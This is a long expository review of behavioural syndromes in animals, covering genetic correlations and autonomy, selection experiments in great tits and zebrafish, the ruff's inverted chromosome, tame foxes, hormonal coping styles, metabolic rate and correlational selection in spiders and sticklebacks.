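In the second row, the population becomes more aggressive even though aggression does not affect survival or breeding. In the third row, the correlation speeds up evolution. A correlation of 0.5 slows some changes but prevents none. With two traits of equal variance, only a perfect correlation would stop the population from becoming both bolder and more peaceful. With three or more traits, a population may be unable to evolve some combinations even if no two traits are perfectly correlated.

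The equation uses the current G, which can change. If the 0.15 in the example comes from linkage disequilibrium, it will shrink once selection stops maintaining it, and bold, peaceful animals will become easier to produce.

### How much genetic correlations limit behavior

To find out how large this effect is in real animals, Dochtermann and Dingemanse went through about 900 articles and collected 35 genetic matrices for behavior from 15 studies. The animals included sticklebacks, great tits, garter snakes, bighorn sheep, dogs, mice, fruit flies and water fleas, and each matrix covered two to six behaviors.

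For each matrix they calculated autonomy, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how freely the traits can evolve, where 1 means that genetic correlations don't constrain them at all. Suppose that selection has to make the animals in the example bolder without changing their aggression. Some of the inherited variation in boldness comes with a change in aggression, so selection can't use it. The usable share is 1 − 0.5², or 0.75. Averaged over every direction in which selection might push the two traits, autonomy in the example is about 0.87.

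Mean autonomy across the 35 matrices was 0.67, with a standard error of 0.08. With only two traits, this would correspond to a genetic correlation of about 0.7, much stronger than the raw correlations between test scores in the previous section. Small samples produce apparent correlations by chance, so Dochtermann and Dingemanse simulated data with no true genetic covariance and used the results to correct each autonomy estimate. The correction raised the estimate for one stickleback population from 0.455 to 0.485, and most corrections were smaller.

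They describe the result as a 33 percent reduction in the ability of populations to respond to selection. This is an average over all possible directions of selection, including many that no population will ever face. In a particular place, selection may favor combinations that are already common, and then the correlation helps. A population that responds more slowly can still reach the best behavior, so the figure doesn't mean that populations end up a third short of it. The figure also doesn't show what causes the correlations, because linkage disequilibrium and pleiotropy could produce the same matrix. The reduction would soon shrink if the cause were linkage disequilibrium, but would persist if it were pleiotropy.

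Fifteen studies are few for a claim about behavior in general, and autonomy varied considerably between species. Dochtermann and Dingemanse also compare behavior with body traits and life-history traits (such as growth and the timing of reproduction), for which they estimate constraints of only 13 to 18 percent. But they calculated those figures from published average correlations, not full matrices, so the finding that behavior is more constrained than bodies is tentative.

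### Breeding for one trait and watching the others

Selection experiments give more direct evidence. If a researcher breeds animals for one behavior and another changes too, the two probably share some genetic basis.

*On the Genetics of Avian Personalities* (van Oers, 2003) describes such experiments with great tits. The researchers hand-reared 81 nestlings from 11 wild broods and tested them at about 40 days old. Each bird entered an unfamiliar room with five artificial trees and scored higher the sooner it visited four of them. Later the researchers put a battery, and then a pink rubber toy, on a perch in the bird's cage and recorded how soon and how closely it approached. They bred the highest scorers with each other to form a fast line and the lowest scorers with each other to form a slow line, using nine pairs for each line over four generations. The average score rose from 6.5 to 15.0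 in the fast line and fell from 6.5 to 2.3 in the slow line.

To rule out the possibility that chicks learn boldness from the parents who feed them, the researchers had wild foster mothers incubate the eggs and mixed chicks from both lines in the same nests. The chicks resembled their biological parents, and their foster parents had no detectable effect. The response to selection implied that about 54 percent of the original variation in the score was inherited. Comparing wild-caught parents with their hand-reared young gave a lower figure, between 25 and 33 percent. Hormones or nutrients in the egg could still have played a part.

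In a second experiment the researchers selected for risk-taking. A bird was about to take a mealworm from a feeding table when a steel plate sprang up in front of it, and they timed how long it took to come back for the worm. After two generations, birds from the line that returned quickly also explored a new room faster. Birds from the fast-exploring line in the first experiment, in turn, came back to the food sooner. Van Oers could therefore estimate a genetic correlation from the two experiments together:

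r_genetic = √[(CR_A / R_A) × (CR_B / R_B)]

Here R_A is how much trait A changed when the researchers bred for A, and CR_A is how much A changed when they bred for B. R_B and CR_B are the corresponding quantities for B. If each trait changes as much when they breed for the other trait as when they breed for it directly, the correlation is 1.

The estimates were 0.51 to 0.66 from individual birds and 0.84 to 1.00 from nest averages. That is a wide range, and some comparisons used only seven nests per line. Each direction also had only one line. In a line founded by nine pairs, gene variants become common or rare by chance, so two unrelated behaviors can shift together. The agreement between the two experiments is reassuring.

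Van Oers thinks pleiotropy is the more likely explanation. Linkage disequilibrium could maintain such a high correlation only if selection were strong and steady, but in the wild, selection on exploration differed between years and between the sexes. Still, he acknowledges that his data can't exclude linkage disequilibrium.

In *The Quantitative Genetic Architecture of the Bold-Shy Continuum in Zebrafish, Danio rerio*, Oswald, Singer and Robison (2013) ran a breeding experiment twice, with new fish and a different observer the second time, to guard against chance results. The researchers stood half a meter from each fish's tank and recorded how often the fish was at the front, near them. For two generations, they bred from the five males and five females that came forward most and, separately, from the five of each sex that stayed back most. Both times, the line bred for coming forward also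 came to swim higher in the water and to feed sooner from the surface, where predators often strike.

In an unfamiliar tank, fish from the shy lines were at first less active and more likely to freeze than fish from the bold lines. After an hour these differences had disappeared, but the bold fish, unexpectedly, now spent more time under cover. Oswald and colleagues also mention earlier work in which genes for stress hormones were more active in shy-line fish, a possible link between the genes and the behavior.

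In the pedigree of 630 fish, an estimated 24 to 30 percent of the variation in each behavior was inherited. The genetic correlations were high. We can calculate how much of each raw correlation is genetic by using these inherited shares in place of repeatabilities in the formula from the previous section.

| Pair of behaviors | Genetic correlation | Raw correlation | Part of the raw correlation due to inherited variation |
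|---|---|---|---|
| Coming forward, swimming high | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Coming forward, feeding quickly | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Swimming high, feeding quickly | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Shared inheritance therefore accounts for between 37 and 71 percent of the raw correlations. The rest comes from influences that affect several of a fish's behaviors at once but aren't reliably passed to its offspring, such as its experiences or its condition that week. Some of the remainder may also come from how the tests were run. A fish that is already near the surface will reach floating food sooner whatever its temperament, and the observer stood in front of the tank in both home-tank tests, so all three scores may partly measure fear of people.

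The experiments show that several forms of boldness and exploration share a genetic basis. Neither experiment included aggression, so we can't conclude from them that boldness and aggression also share genes. Earlier studies found that great tits that explore quickly also tend to be more aggressive, but a correlation between behaviors doesn't establish that the same genes affect both.

### The same genetic structure in four cricket populations

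If the same genes tie behaviors together everywhere through pleiotropy, populations that have long lived apart should still have similar genetic correlations. If selection created the correlations through linkage disequilibrium, they should differ wherever selection has differed.

Royauté, Hedrick and Dochtermann (2020), in *Behavioural syndromes shape evolutionary trajectories via conserved genetic architecture*, tested this with field crickets from California, Arizona and two places in New Mexico. They bred the crickets in the laboratory and tested 946 of them over three generations. Each cricket had to leave an artificial burrow, move about an open arena, and walk on paper soaked in diluted droppings of leopard geckos, which eat crickets. The researchers took seven measurements and estimated a separate G for each population.

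The researchers concluded that the populations share a syndrome with three main dimensions. In one of these, more active crickets left the burrow sooner and were more likely to ignore signs of a predator. The populations differed in average behavior, but mostly along the shared dimensions, as the researchers would expect if genetic correlations had channeled evolution. Average autonomy across the four populations was 0.57, a somewhat stronger constraint than the 0.67 in the meta-analysis.

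However, the evidence that the structure is the same in every population is mixed. The researchers did not detect a difference between the shared dimensions and what they would expect by chance if the populations were alike, but failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing a similarity. They also compared the combination of traits with the most inherited variation in each population. Two of the six pairs were closely aligned, at 0.89 and 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. The other four ranged from 0.23 to 0.59, which is not clearly different from chance.

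Similar selection in all four places could also produce similar correlations. Royauté and colleagues consider this unlikely because the sites differ in climate, predators and parasites, and some are more than 1,500 kilometers apart.

Their third piece of evidence is that the average genetic correlation did not fall between the second laboratory generation (0.36) and the third (0.38). The crickets mated at random within their populations, so a correlation due to linkage disequilibrium should have roughly halved, to 0.18. This favors pleiotropy or very close linkage. But the third generation had only 163 crickets, and the researchers averaged the absolute values of the correlations, so random error could keep the average from falling toward zero. They also had no replicate lines, and they say this result is not conclusive by itself.

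By contrast, an earlier study of sticklebacks found genetic correlations that differed between two populations. Crickets and sticklebacks may differ in this respect. A correlation may also come partly from pleiotropy and partly from linkage disequilibrium, as Royauté and colleagues acknowledge. In the preprint *Sex-specific behavioral syndromes allow the independent evolution of behavioral dimorphism*, the same researchers argue that syndromes can differ between males and females, which would let the sexes evolve apart to some extent even though they share most of their genes.

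### The ruff's inverted chromosome

In most of these examples, many genes probably each have a small effect. The ruff, a sandpiper, has a much tighter cluster of traits, which biologists have traced to one region of one chromosome.

Male ruffs belong to one of three types for life. *A comparison of the association between large haplotype blocks under selection* reports that 80 to 95 percent of males are independents. These males have showy, usually dark plumage and fight one another for places on the display grounds where females choose mates. Satellites have pale plumage and don't fight. They display submissively beside an independent and mate when the independent is distracted. Faeders are the smallest and rarest type, look and act like females, and mate by stealth. Independents have high blood levels of testosterone, while satellites and faeders have low testosterone and high levels of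 androstenedione, a weaker hormone that the body can convert to and from testosterone.

Satellites and faeders carry a stretch of chromosome with about 100 genes in reverse order. This inversion happened about 3.8 million years ago. An inversion suppresses recombination, so the genes inside it are inherited as a block, which biologists call a supergene (McGrath, 2023, *Unmasking the Supergene Beneath the Ruff's Mating Strategies*). A chick that inherits two inverted copies dies, so every satellite and faeder has one inverted copy and one ordinary copy.

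Linkage disequilibrium can thus last for millions of years if something prevents recombination. For this reason, Dochtermann and Dingemanse treat inversions as similar to pleiotropy in their long-term effects, even though an inversion may involve many separate genes. Inverted and ordinary copies rarely exchange DNA, but the satellite version arose when they did. Loveland, Zemella and colleagues (2025), in *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs*, date its origin to about 70,000 years ago, while the earlier review *How inversion variants can shape neural circuitry* gives about 500,000.

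Loveland and colleagues compared gene activity in the brain, glands, liver and testes of the three types to find which gene in the block accounts for the difference in hormones. The gene that stood out was *HSD17B2*, which codes for an enzyme that turns testosterone into androstenedione. It was more active in satellites and faeders in many tissues, and nearly all of its activity in the brain came from the inverted copy. The difference was most extreme in the blood, where the gene was almost inactive in independents and very active in the other two types. The blood samples came from only nine males.

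The enzyme itself had also changed. In laboratory tests, the faeder version processed testosterone more than three times as efficiently as the independent version, and the satellite version was in between. Changing one amino acid was enough to double the enzyme's efficiency.

Loveland and colleagues expected to find little testosterone in the testes of satellites and faeders, but found seven to eight times as much as in those of independents. The gene was not especially active in the testes, which need testosterone to produce sperm. These males seem to make plenty of testosterone and break it down once it enters the blood, so they stay fertile while the rest of the body receives little of it.

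This looks like pleiotropy inside a supergene, because a change in one enzyme alters a hormone that acts on many tissues. But the link from the hormone to aggression is an inference. Loveland and colleagues did not test it by changing the gene in a living bird, and they write only that the altered hormone levels may underlie the differences in aggression. Other genes in the supergene may cause some of the differences in size, plumage or courtship.

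Ornithologists described the ruff's fighting and non-fighting males decades before anyone found the chromosomal inversion that causes the difference. A language model could therefore have learned that pale males don't fight from text written before anyone knew why.

### Tame foxes and the neural crest

Foxes are the most famous case in which selecting for one behavior appeared to change a set of traits. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment with silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox that farmers raised for fur. In each generation he and his colleagues, later led by Lyudmila Trut, bred the foxes that were least fearful and aggressive toward people. Within several generations, some foxes whined for attention and licked their handlers. Some also had white patches, floppy ears or curled tails, which the researchers had not selected for.

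There is little doubt that the behavior changed. Oswald and colleagues cite a separate program with blue foxes, a form of the Arctic fox, in which tameness responded to selection within three generations even though only 12 to 20 percent of the variation was inherited. The claim that tameness brings the bodily traits with it is more controversial.

In *The "Domestication Syndrome" in Mammals* (2014), Adam Wilkins, Richard Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed a mechanism based on the neural crest, a group of cells in the early embryo that migrate to many parts of the body. These cells form pigment cells, parts of the face, teeth and ears, and the inner part of the adrenal glands, which releases adrenaline. Breeding from calm animals may favor those with somewhat fewer or less active neural crest cells, because their adrenal glands respond less strongly to a fright. Fewer pigment cells would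 then reach some areas of skin, leaving white patches. The ears might lack stiff cartilage, and the snout and teeth might be smaller. Wilkins and colleagues suggested that many genes contribute, each with a small effect. This is a form of pleiotropy, because the traits depend on the same cells and so occur together.

Kathryn Lord and colleagues objected in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). The ancestors of Belyaev's foxes came from fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century, and some foxes there were already tame or had white spots. If so, selection for tameness did not create the spots. A few founders may have carried variants for both traits, and inbreeding in a small population could have made those variants common. Lord and colleagues also found that few other domestic species have the full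 set of traits, and that researchers disagree about which traits belong to it.

Trut's group reported white patches more often in the tame line than in unselected farm foxes, and the history of the stock does not by itself explain that difference. But most of the tame foxes had no patches, and with only one selected line, the variants could have become more common by chance, as they could have in the great tit lines. The neural crest hypothesis could still be right, because it doesn't depend on foxes alone. To test it in foxes, researchers would need to breed several tame lines and several unselected lines from wild animals, then see whether white patches became more common in every tame line.

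## Shared hormones, stress responses and energy use

Hormones are one way that genes affect behavior, probably in the ruff and perhaps in tame foxes. If one hormone influences fighting, risk-taking and activity, animals with more of it may differ from others in all three, whatever the reason they have more. Biologists call this hormonal pleiotropy. They have made a similar argument about how fast an animal uses energy.

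### How one hormone can change several behaviors

In male birds and mammals, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, signals the pituitary gland to release hormones into the blood. These hormones cause the testes to make testosterone, which reaches almost every tissue. There it binds to receptors, proteins inside cells that then turn certain genes up or down. As a result, muscle cells grow and some brain circuits become more likely to produce singing, courtship or attack.

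Stress hormones follow a similar route. When an animal meets a threat, the hypothalamus and pituitary signal to the outer part of the adrenal glands, or to the equivalent tissue in fish. This tissue releases cortisol in fish and humans, and mainly corticosterone in birds and mice. This chain, called the HPA axis, takes minutes to act. The sympathetic nerves, which speed up the heart and trigger adrenaline release, act within seconds.

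Whether a hormone links two behaviors depends on how sensitive each behavior is to it. If the hormone affects both boldness and aggression and nothing else connects them, then

r(boldness, aggression) = r(hormone, boldness) × r(hormone, aggression)

If a hormone has a correlation of 0.5 with each of two behaviors, the behaviors have a correlation of only 0.25 with each other. If one of the behaviors is aggression and its brain circuits lack receptors for the hormone, their correlation is zero.

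A correlation between a hormone and a behavior can't show that the hormone causes the behavior, because behavior and surroundings also change hormone levels. According to the challenge hypothesis, which John Wingfield and colleagues proposed in 1990, male birds produce more testosterone when rivals challenge them, so a male may have high testosterone because he fights a lot. Bell (2019) credits this hypothesis with drawing personality researchers' attention to how an animal's social environment affects its physiology. To test whether a hormone affects behavior, researchers have to raise or lower it experimentally.

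In 1849, before hormones were discovered, the German physiologist Arnold Berthold showed that the testes affect both a cockerel's body and its behavior. He removed the testes of young cockerels, which grew up with small combs and did not crow, fight or court hens like other males. When he put a testis back into a castrated bird's abdomen, the bird developed normally. The operation had cut the nerves to the testis, so the signal had to travel in the blood.

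In the 1980s Ellen Ketterson, Val Nolan and colleagues began a long series of experiments on wild dark-eyed juncos, small North American sparrows. They placed tubes of testosterone under the skin of some males, which kept the hormone near its spring peak, and gave other males empty tubes. The treated males sang more, ranged more widely and fed their chicks less. They fathered more chicks with other males' mates but did not survive as well.

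Other species respond differently. When Lynn and colleagues (2002) gave testosterone to male chestnut-collared longspurs, a prairie songbird, the males kept caring for their chicks. A species can apparently lose one effect of a hormone and keep others, so a hormonal link between traits can break even if the hormone doesn't change.

The effect of a stress hormone can also depend on the dose, the timing and the situation. Øverli, Kotzian and Winberg (2002), in *Effects of cortisol on aggression and locomotor activity in rainbow trout*, mixed cortisol into the food of trout that lived alone. After an hour, it made the fish swim more if an intruder was present, but not if they were undisturbed. After two days, the treated fish were less active and less aggressive. A researcher could not use a cortisol reading alone to predict which of these effects would occur.

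These experiments show that a hormone can change several behaviors at once, but not that it causes the ordinary differences between untreated animals. An implant may alter hormone levels more, or for longer, than happens naturally.

### Coping styles

Koolhaas and colleagues (1999), in *Coping styles in animals*, proposed that many animals' responses to stress fall along one main line between the proactive and reactive styles. Proactive animals try to control or escape a threat, while reactive animals tend to keep still and adjust to what happens. *Central corticotropin releasing factor and social stress* lists these differences:

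| | Proactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | High | Low |
| Learned freezing where something bad has happened | Low | High |
| Forming routines | High | Low |
| HPA response (cortisol or corticosterone) | Low | High |
| Sympathetic response (faster heart, adrenaline) | High | Low |
| Parasympathetic response (slower heart) | Low | High |

The theory also explains why both types persist. Proactive animals should do better where conditions stay the same, because their routines keep working, and reactive animals should do better where conditions change.

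Much of the evidence comes from lines of mice bred for how quickly or slowly males attack other males. *Top-down and bottom-up control of stress-coping* summarizes how the lines differ. The fast attackers struggled for longer in the forced swim test, in which a mouse swims in a container it can't leave. They were also less flexible, more impulsive and more prone to routine. The slow attackers withdrew after losing a fight and released much more of the stress hormone corticosterone, for longer.

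The fast attackers also had more of one type of corticosterone receptor in the limbic system, a group of brain regions involved in emotion. Drugs that block this receptor reversed some aspects of the fast attackers' profile. This is better evidence for a hormonal mechanism than the breeding results alone, because the drugs changed the animals' behavior without changing their genes. But corticosterone probably isn't the whole explanation, because the reversal was partial and the lines also differ in the activity of serotonin and dopamine, two chemicals that carry signals between brain cells.

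Pottinger and Carrick bred rainbow trout for their hormone response to stress. They confined the fish in a small space, measured their cortisol afterwards, and bred one line from the fish with the highest levels and another from those with the lowest. According to *Contrasting Coping Styles Meet the Wall*, which used fish from the sixth generation, the low-cortisol line largely matches the proactive style of mammals and the high-cortisol line the reactive style. Low-cortisol fish usually start to feed sooner in an unfamiliar tank and win fights against high-cortisol fish of the same size.

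The two lines' behavior later changed after the fish were transported, but the difference in cortisol persisted throughout. *Behavioral plasticity in rainbow trout with divergent coping styles* (Ruiz-Gomez and colleagues, 2008) reports what happened after third-generation trout were moved from Britain to Norway. After the journey, the high-cortisol fish fed sooner than the low-cortisol fish and beat them in fights. A year later they still fed sooner, but neither line was dominant. In the next generation, the low-cortisol fish won fights again, and the lines no longer differed in feeding.

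Boldness and dominance switched between the high- and low-cortisol lines while their cortisol responses stayed the same, so the cortisol response does not fix the whole coping style. The high-cortisol fish had lost more weight on the journey, and Ruiz-Gomez and colleagues suggest that this explains the reversal. A hungry fish may have to take risks whatever its coping style.

Breeding zebrafish for a behavior also changed their hormone response. *Differences in interactions between brain regions across personality types while learning* studies a shy line, bred to freeze a lot in a new tank, and a bold line, bred to freeze little. The lines also differ in five other stress tests, and the shy line releases cortisol faster. The bold fish learn more quickly to expect a reward, and the shy fish learn more quickly to fear something.

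### Testing coping styles in unselected animals

Selectively bred lines are extreme, and an ordinary population may lack the same cluster of traits. In *Testing the predictions of coping styles theory in threespined sticklebacks*, researchers measured boldness, cortisol and learning in fish from a natural population. Each fish learned that one color led to a reward. The researchers then switched the reward to the other color to test how quickly the fish could abandon a routine.

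The fish that released more cortisol were more timid after a simulated predator attack, as the theory predicts, and slower to learn the first color. But they did no better than the other fish after the switch, so they did not show the flexibility that reactive animals are supposed to have. In the theory, that flexibility is why reactive animals survive alongside proactive ones.

A later experiment from the same laboratory had a more favorable result. *Predictors of individual variation in reversal learning performance in three-spined sticklebacks* (Bensky and Bell, 2020) tested each fish's response to a strange object, willingness to enter a new place and persistence at a barrier. According to the laboratory's summary, *Individual differences in behavior predict early reversal learning performance in stickleback* (2020), these behaviors predicted how well the fish coped with a reversal, in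 a pattern that suggests a trade-off between coping styles. The two experiments' results are hard to reconcile without more experiments. *Linking personality and cognition* (2018), a meta-analysis, found that personality and learning are related across many species but that the direction of the relationship varies greatly.

Evidence for a general stress axis is weaker in wild birds. Arnold, Herborn and Henderson (2016), in *Individual variation in corticosterone and personality traits in the blue tit*, brought blue tits briefly into captivity and found that more active birds had less corticosterone at rest, but only among females. Resting corticosterone was unrelated to exploration and avoidance of novelty, so it was not associated with the whole cluster.

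### The energy hypothesis

An animal's resting metabolic rate is the rate at which it uses energy while lying still. Researchers estimate it from how much oxygen the animal consumes. Animals with a higher rate may need more food. To get it, they may have to leave shelter sooner, feed while a predator is near, or fight for the places with the most food. The same need could make an animal both bold and aggressive.

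This depends on how the animal budgets its energy. *The covariance between metabolic rate and behaviour varies across behaviours* (Mathot, Dingemanse and Nakagawa, 2018 manuscript; journal article 2019) compares three models of energy budgeting. The table applies them to two imaginary fish, one whose resting metabolism uses 10 units of energy a day and one whose resting metabolism uses 14.

| Model | Total energy used per day | Left for activity | What the fish with higher resting costs should do |
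|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | 30 and 30 | 20 and 16 | Eat the same, and do less that costs energy |
| Independent | 30 and 34 | 20 and 20 | Eat more, and be equally active |
| Performance | 30 and 40 | 20 and 26 | Eat more and do more |

Only the performance model predicts that animals with a high metabolic rate will do more of both the behaviors that bring in food and those that use up energy. Even under that model, a fish that needs more food could get it by taking more risks or by defending a feeding place. If some fish did the first and others the second, the shared need for energy could make boldness and aggression negatively correlated. The hypothesis is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why each behavior varies than of why the behaviors go together.

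Feeding experiments test one step of the argument, that an animal in need of food takes more risks. Moran, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues combined 126 studies in which researchers gave some animals less or poorer food than others, in *Poor nutritional condition promotes high-risk behaviours*. Poorly fed animals took about 26 percent more risks on average (95 percent confidence interval 15 to 38 percent). The largest effect was on feeding in the presence of danger, where risk-taking roughly doubled. The effect was close to zero on leaving a refuge to enter a new environment, a very common test of boldness.

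On average, well-fed animals in the experiments were more cautious. They have more future breeding to lose, which should make them careful. The opposite result was also plausible, because a well-fed animal may be stronger and better able to escape, which would make the same action safer. Some publication bias is likely, because the results that Moran and colleagues could get only by writing to researchers showed an effect of about 10 percent, which was not distinguishable from zero.

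The experiments show that hunger causes risk-taking, but a hungry animal may become cautious again after a few good meals, which would be a change within one individual. The energy hypothesis can explain a syndrome only if some animals need more food than others for much of their lives.

Studies of individual animals have found conflicting relationships between metabolic rate and behavior. *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations* found that, among 797 fish, those with higher resting rates moved farther and left shelter more often, but the correlations were only 0.18 and 0.08. In *Spontaneous activity rates and resting metabolism* (2020), more active individuals had lower resting rates, with a correlation of −0.58, as the allocation model predicts. *Metabolic rate does not explain performance on a short-term memory task* found no link between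 metabolic rate and either boldness or fear of new objects in young chickens, although both behaviors were repeatable.

The link between metabolism and personality may depend on conditions. *Body length rather than routine metabolic rate and body condition* found no such link in zebrafish, but it describes an experiment by Killen and colleagues on European sea bass. After a simulated predator attack, sea bass with high metabolic rates came out of shelter sooner than others, but only when the water was low in oxygen.

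Metabolic rate and behavior can also be linked because something else affects both. *Associations between metabolic rate and personality in a free-living small mammal* found a syndrome in which animals that were more willing to enter an open arena also traveled farther and explored more. Animals born later in the season scored higher on all three behaviors and had higher resting metabolic rates. After the researchers accounted for birth date, none of the behaviors was directly associated with resting metabolic rate. Without that adjustment, metabolism might have looked like the cause of the syndrome.

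### How much internal states explain

Niemelä and Dingemanse (2018), in *Meta-analysis reveals weak associations between intrinsic state and personality*, combined studies of metabolism, hormones, energy reserves and body size. Animals that were more aggressive, bold, exploratory or active tended to have higher values of these states, but state and behavior shared only about 5 percent of the variation among individuals.

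A state that shares 5 percent of its variation with a behavior has a correlation of about 0.22 with it. If a state is correlated this strongly with both boldness and aggression, by the product formula it would produce a correlation of 0.22 × 0.22, or about 0.05, between them. The average among-individual correlation between behaviors, estimated earlier from the 2012 meta-analysis, was about 0.20 to 0.42 if syndromes exist. One typical state would therefore explain between an eighth and a quarter of that average correlation.

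Mathot and colleagues found a somewhat stronger association for metabolic rate alone. Across 163 estimates from 48 species, its average correlation with behavior was about 0.26 (interval 0.05 to 0.44). The correlation was moderate to strong for boldness, dominance, foraging, and struggling or fleeing when handled. It was close to zero for activity, exploration and sociability, though the estimate for sociability came from only three studies.

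This pattern fits the performance model best, as Mathot and colleagues argue. They defined dominance as priority access to food and boldness as returning to food quickly after a disturbance, so these two behaviors may go together in animals that need to eat more. But metabolic rate can't easily explain why bold animals are also exploratory if it has almost no correlation with exploration. The correlation between metabolic rate and behavior was about 0.29 in animals that depend on outside heat, such as fish and insects, and 0.15 in birds and mammals, a difference that could be due to chance. Mathot and colleagues predicted a stronger correlation in breeding animals and in free-living animals, which they expected to be shorter of energy, but it was no stronger in either group.

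The average correlations between internal states and behavior could be low because biologists measure internal states badly. In *Metabolic rates, and not hormone levels, are a likely mediator*, Holtmann, Lagisz and Nakagawa (2017) found that repeatability in birds was moderate to high for metabolic rate and behavior but low for hormone levels. Hormone levels were more repeatable after a stressful event than at rest. Suppose birds' long-run hormone levels correlate at 0.5 with their long-run boldness, and repeatability is 0.2 for the hormone and 0.4 for boldness. If short-term changes in the two are unrelated, one blood sample and one boldness test per bird would give a correlation of only 0.14.

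Niemelä and Dingemanse found that only 22 percent of the studies that claimed to estimate associations between individuals actually did so. Noisy measurement can't fully explain the weak correlations, though. Among-individual correlations avoid most of the weakening that noise causes, yet Mathot and colleagues found no difference between the 41 estimates of this kind and the 122 raw correlations. Holtmann and colleagues' result is also evidence against hormones as a cause of consistent behavior. If a bird's hormone level really changes from week to week, and isn't just hard to measure, it can't be what keeps the bird's behavior consistent.

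More seriously, researchers may be measuring the wrong thing. In the mice, the lines differed in the number of receptors in the brain, which a blood sample would not reveal. *Stress-induced peak (but not resting) metabolism correlates with mating display intensity* reports that correlation in 30 male guppies, and a study that measured only resting metabolism would have missed it. Oxygen consumption may also be an inaccurate measure of an animal's energy needs, because individuals differ in how much usable energy they get from each molecule of oxygen.

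The weak averages are therefore evidence against one easily measured state producing most syndromes, but the experiments do support the claim that hormones and hunger change behavior. Several weak causes could also add up. If five independent states each had a correlation of 0.22 with both boldness and aggression, together they would produce a correlation of about 0.25 between the two. But hormones, metabolism and body size affect one another, so they are unlikely to be independent. Behavior can also change the state that influences it, and *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* (Dingemanse and Wolf, 2010) reviews models of this feedback.

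The evidence in humans is no stronger. Across 25 pooled samples with 3,964 people, testosterone and cortisol in saliva had mostly weak, nonsignificant associations with the five main personality traits. Even the significant associations were tiny, such as −0.05 between testosterone and conscientiousness. Popular writing often treats testosterone as a single source of boldness, aggression and dominance. A language model trained on such writing could learn to link these traits more tightly than the hormone does in people.

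## Selection for combinations of traits

A shared gene or hormone can explain why a fish is both bold and aggressive, but not why its population keeps the combination for thousands of generations. Under the constraint hypothesis, evolution can't easily separate the two traits, even where bold, peaceful fish would do better. According to the adaptive hypothesis, the combination lasts because bold, aggressive animals and shy, peaceful ones leave more young than animals with the other two pairings.

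### What each hypothesis predicts

Researchers can test the two hypotheses by comparing populations, as in the cricket study. A shared mechanism should produce the same correlation in every population, whereas selection should produce it only where the combination of traits improves fitness. If selection is responsible, populations in similar conditions should therefore have similar syndromes.

Peiman and Robinson (2012), in *Diversifying and correlational selection on behavior toward conspecific and heterospecific competitors*, use a landscape to describe how trait correlations can be adaptive. Animals further east are bolder, animals further north are more aggressive, and animals on higher ground leave more young. If the landscape has a single peak, selection moves the whole population toward it, and no adaptive correlation develops. If it has a ridge running from shy and peaceful to bold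 and aggressive, animals anywhere along the ridge do equally well and animals on either side do worse. This correlational selection spreads the population along the ridge, so bolder animals tend to be more aggressive.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much correlation such selection can produce. Suppose that a fish's chance of surviving to breed, relative to the average fish, is

1 + 0.2 × boldness × aggression

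with both traits measured in standard deviations from the mean. A fish one standard deviation above average in both traits has a relative chance of 1.2, and so does a fish one standard deviation below average in both. Mismatched fish have 0.8. If the traits start out uncorrelated, they will have a correlation of 0.2 among the survivors.

Much less of this reaches the next generation. If each trait has a genetic variance of 0.3, one round of selection adds only 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018 to the genetic covariance. When separate, unlinked genes affect the two traits, reproduction then halves the total. The covariance among newborn fish levels off at 0.018, where selection adds as much as reproduction removes. This is a genetic correlation of 0.06, so even fairly strong selection would have to recreate most of the syndrome among the adults of every generation.

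Selection can achieve more through pleiotropy or through genes that lie close together on a chromosome. The two hypotheses are therefore partly compatible. Selection may build a shared mechanism because the combination improves fitness, and the mechanism may then limit how the population's descendants evolve when conditions change. Dochtermann and Dingemanse's estimate of an average constraint of about 33 percent is consistent with this, since a constraint of that size slows evolution without stopping it.

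### The fishing spider

The classic case for constraint comes from female fishing spiders. In 1997, Göran Arnqvist and Stefan Henriksson proposed that in the European species *Dolomedes fimbriatus*, females' juvenile voracity may persist into adulthood and cause them to lose mates. Voracious juveniles grow larger, and larger females lay more eggs.

Voracity can spread even though it sometimes prevents a female from reproducing. Suppose that a voracious juvenile grows large enough to lay 260 eggs, compared with 200 for a more restrained one, but that one voracious female in ten kills every suitor and leaves no young. Voracious females would then average 234 fertile eggs, still more than the restrained females' 200. A female that was voracious when young but tolerant of males as an adult would average 260, more than either. The constraint hypothesis explains why such females have not replaced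 the others by supposing that one inherited tendency affects aggression at both ages.

Chadwick Johnson and Andrew Sih tested the idea in a North American relative, *Dolomedes triton*. In 2005 they reported that females that were more voracious toward prey were also more likely to attack males before mating, as the hypothesis requires. Their 2007 study looked for consistent boldness across feeding, courtship and care of the eggs. Smith and Blumstein (2012) summarize the result as a boldness syndrome in adults but not in juveniles. This counts against a strict version of the hypothesis, in which the same tendency links behaviors throughout life, but does not rule out a looser version in which only the tendency to attack carries over.

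The explanation also doesn't apply to every spider species in which females eat males. Simona Kralj-Fišer and colleagues (2012) studied a different species, *Nephilengys livida*, and stated their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Mate quality, not aggressive spillover, explains sexual cannibalism in a size-dimorphic spider*. If females mostly kill poor mates, the killing may be a form of mate choice. A correlation between how females feed and whether they kill males therefore supports the constraint hypothesis only if killing males harms the female.

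### Sticklebacks with and without predators

Three-spined sticklebacks are small fish that have settled in many separate lakes, ponds and streams, some with predatory fish and some without. Researchers can therefore check whether the species has the same syndrome under different conditions.

Alison Bell compared two Californian populations in *Behavioural differences between individuals and two populations of stickleback* (2005). Activity, aggression and boldness near a predator were positively correlated in the population that lived with more predators, both in the raw scores and in their inherited components, but not in the other population. This is inconsistent with at least the strict form of the constraint hypothesis, because both populations belong to the same species and presumably have much the same hormones and brain circuits.

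An earlier study by Bell and Judy Stamps followed individual fish as they grew up. According to Smith and Blumstein, individuals in a population with strong predation changed their behavior during development, but the correlations between behaviors stayed the same. A fish that became bolder must usually have become more aggressive too. This suggests that a mechanism ties the traits together, so the population that best fits the adaptive hypothesis also shows signs of a constraint.

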